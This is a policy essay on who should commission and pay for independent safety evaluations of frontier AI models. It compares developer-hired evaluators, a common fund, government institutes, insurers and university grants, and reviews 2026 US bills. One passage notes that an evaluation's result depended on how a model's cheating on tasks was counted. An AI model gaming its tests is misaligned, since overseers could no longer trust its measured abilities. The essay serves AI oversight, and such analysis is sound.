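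Random assignment is harder in a small field. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while perhaps only two or three organisations could properly test whether a new AI model helps with biological weapons. Each would deal with the same few developers repeatedly, and its staff might hope to work for one of them. A lottery would stop developers from choosing their evaluators, but it would not remove these ties.

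Repeat checks also deter less when each evaluator does only a few assessments. An auditor who faked 10 factory visits, each with a separate 20% chance of a repeat check, had an 89% chance of being checked at least once. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that does two large assessments a year would have a 36% chance of being checked that year. A sensible scheme would therefore repeat part of every important assessment.

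Those checks would often have no correct answer to compare against. Pollution can be measured with standard instruments and compared with legal limits, but METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second evaluator, they might copy its mistakes. Paying evaluators for accuracy makes sense only for narrow questions, such as whether someone scored a fixed set of answers correctly.

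Kalkar and colleagues also cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading labs, so an assessment can be out of date before anyone finishes checking it. But a second evaluator can test exactly the same model if the developer keeps a copy, whereas in Gujarat a factory's pollution could change between the auditor's visit and the repeat check.

The biggest difference is legal power. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that didn't submit an audit. An AI evaluator with guaranteed funding still can't do much if the developer refuses access, and few governments can yet punish a developer for a bad result.

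### Five ways to arrange it

| Who commissions the test | Who can punish an unwelcome finding | The new conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else next time | Evaluators compete to be lenient |
| A common fund, with an outside body assigning the work | The body that assigns the work, or the developers if they can stop paying | Evaluators try to please that body |
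| A government institute | Ministers, and developers if access is voluntary | The government may want its own companies to win |
| An insurer | The developer, by changing insurer | The insurer wants the customer, and ignores harm it doesn't cover |
| A university with a public grant | The grant-maker, or a developer that closes an account | Researchers want striking results and further grants |

Under any arrangement, an evaluator has someone to please. A sensible choice depends on what the test is for and on whose displeasure would do the least harm.

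### When the developer hires

The Frontier Model Forum makes the developers' case, arguing that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that developers can bring them in when and where testing is likely to be most useful. An evaluator the developer has chosen can also start sooner because no official has to approve the contract, which is an advantage when a new model comes out every couple of months.

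A developer that chooses its own evaluators can shop for a favorable result, which can mislead even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. If the developer can keep trying evaluators until one passes the model, and hide the failures, the chance of a false pass rises from 30% to 83%. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation before it starts, and then to publish its result, would prevent much of this.

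An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. The aim is to keep the speed of private evaluators while adding public control. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the goals and private regulators compete to check whether companies meet them. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials do and can update their tests faster.

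LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their IVO. Competition improves a product when customers want a better one, but a developer may want a lenient evaluation. A government could revoke a lenient IVO's licence, but only if it noticed the leniency. Gujarat's regulator could decertify auditors under the old system, and false reports were still common.

### A common fund

If developers pay into a shared fund, they no longer pay their evaluators directly. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million at the time. A non-profit would select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Not counting salaries, $10 million would cover 250 projects that cost as much as the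 Princeton-led comparison of AI agents.

Developers who pay into a voluntary fund can still retaliate collectively by stopping their contributions. Kalkar and colleagues describe a partial solution from Meta, which put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, the body that hears appeals about deleted posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the Board will still need more from Meta when the trust runs out.

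They therefore want a law that makes companies pay. Under their plan, IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a test plan, and a committee would compare the bids on quality before price. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or missing qualifications, but couldn't choose a replacement. The fund would pay for completed work, with no bonus for either a favourable result or a long list of failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block. These tests could serve as Gujarat's missing rechecks.

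Under the plan, a company that refused to provide evidence would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator could make a binding decision. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that the available evidence was insufficient, so the company couldn't pass by withholding it.

Compulsory fees have worked elsewhere, but the precedents support only part of this plan. American public companies, for example, must pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose the auditors themselves. Gujarat is a closer model for assigning evaluators to companies. Some of the researchers also have an interest in the plan because they work for evaluation organisations, which could receive money from such a fund.

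A powerful fund could itself put pressure on evaluators. If one committee awards most of the work, an evaluator that embarrasses the committee may struggle to survive. The plan also needs an oversight body, an arbitrator, certification bodies and others, many of which don't yet exist, and they would have to work quickly enough for a model to be tested before its release. A smaller version could start with the most dangerous models and randomly assign evaluators from a short list with contracts already in place, which would avoid a new round of bidding for every release.

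### Government testing

Only a government can make testing compulsory, punish a company for refusing, and share classified information with the testers. A public institute also doesn't depend on developers for contracts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that outside testing may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where companies lack the necessary data or expertise.

Today's institutes mostly can't compel a developer to cooperate. They can also lose staff to companies that pay more, and a new government can change their priorities. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect even the body that licenses evaluators from political shifts and government salary caps.

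Taxpayers needn't cover the whole cost. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. Both arrangements leave the final choice to a public agency. But an agency that relies on fees may worry about upsetting the industry that pays them. Parliament or Congress could reduce this pressure by setting the fees years in advance.

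### Insurers

Insurance has a good record with older machines. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, whose organisations now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

LawAI wants to require AI developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that accepts a dangerous model could lose its own money, so it has a reason to commission honest tests. If the developer moves to another insurer, the new one faces the same risk. This is an important advantage over an IVO, which might lose only its reputation after a bad assessment.

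The argument is weaker for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds the policy's limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its policy covers $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. A $5 million test that led to halving the risk would save society $50 million but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't buy it.

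Insurers would also struggle to set a price. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on how best to model the risks of advanced AI. It explains that engineers can often list how a nuclear plant might fail, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has specified. An insurer that can't estimate a risk may refuse to cover it or charge too much. Insurance seems better suited to common, limited harms, such as a medical chatbot giving bad advice, if the law makes the developer liable for them.

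### Public grants to universities

A public grant lets researchers choose a question that no developer, insurer or official asked. The Mount Sinai team could test whether a chatbot showed a suicide helpline, and they did not first have to convince anyone that the result would help sell the product. Researchers can also publish their methods for others to check, and a multi-year grant would let them study more than one model.

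Grant-funded research is less useful for deciding whether a company may release a model next week. Even with early access, university researchers may not want to repeat the same routine test, and journals publish slowly. Researchers also need the next grant, so a government that dislikes research on a topic can reduce it by cutting grants, without criticising any particular finding.

One way to protect researchers is to separate funders from the people who judge the work. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers. Its research and review committees assess projects independently of the funders and of each other. A similar institute for AI could take money from governments and developers without letting either choose the projects.

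Kalkar and colleagues propose giving part of their common fund to open grants for reusable methods and training. They would keep these grant decisions separate from contracts for official evaluations, so a university could criticise the official tests without risking paid work. This seems a better use of academics than asking them to compete for every launch assessment, because they could also test whether the official evaluators' methods work.

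### The law in late 2026

Most enacted laws create a market for outside evaluation but don't require AI developers to use it. Kalkar and colleagues list the main American measures as of October 2026. The table adds to their list the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September.

| Measure | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who selects and pays the evaluator? |
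|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | The state designates IVOs, and developers decide whether to use one |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The register doesn't assign auditors |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | No official body designates auditors, who must be financially independent of the developers |
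| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | No, it creates a pilot | The state approves up to five IVOs, and developers would typically choose and pay |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft of June 2026 | It proposes audits of frontier models twice a year | A federal institute would license the IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | It would be, twice a year for very large developers | The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and developers would typically choose and pay |
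| EU Code of Practice | In certain situations, for companies that have signed | The Code created no common fund |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No, it is voluntary | In practice, OpenAI has chosen its own assessors |

LawAI said SB 813 had failed, but Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September. The version LawAI discussed would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. Kalkar and colleagues mention no such protection in the enacted law. They say that organisations seeking IVO status must get a state designation by 2028, and that developers don't have to hire them.

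Connecticut rewards companies for taking part rather than requiring them to. A company with a certificate from an approved IVO can use it as supporting evidence in a civil case, though the certificate doesn't fully protect it from liability. This reward also gives companies a reason to look for the most lenient of the five IVOs. The state could reduce that temptation by assigning IVOs to companies at random during the pilot, which would also show whether random assignment works for AI.

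Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks, but its audits concern catastrophic risks, so they may do little to reveal ordinary faults such as bad medical advice. The phrase "financially independent" could also mean only that auditors can't own a developer's shares, in which case the developer could still choose and pay them, as Gujarat's factories did. If it also bars auditors from depending on a developer's fees, the state will need another way to fund the audits.

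The FRONTIER AI Act would send the IVOs' reports to federal officials, which doesn't make them public. In their summary of the American measures, Kalkar and colleagues mention no duty to publish evaluation results, but the summary is short and could have left one out. They propose that every evaluation produce a public statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company had to fix something.

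The earlier federal draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would stop developers from punishing honest evaluators with lawsuits, but it would protect careless evaluators too. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so a federal law based on it could weaken the states' rules before Illinois's audits begin.

Developers are also trying to influence what happens after an evaluation. Anthropic has suggested a bill to Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a high threshold may keep officials from blocking useful products over minor faults, but developers could ignore the evaluator's other findings, much as they can today.

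The White House Accord is weaker than any compulsory scheme. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues worry that such self-regulation will devalue independent verification. The accord may still bring in auditors sooner than Congress would, but a company that dislikes their findings can replace them or leave the accord.
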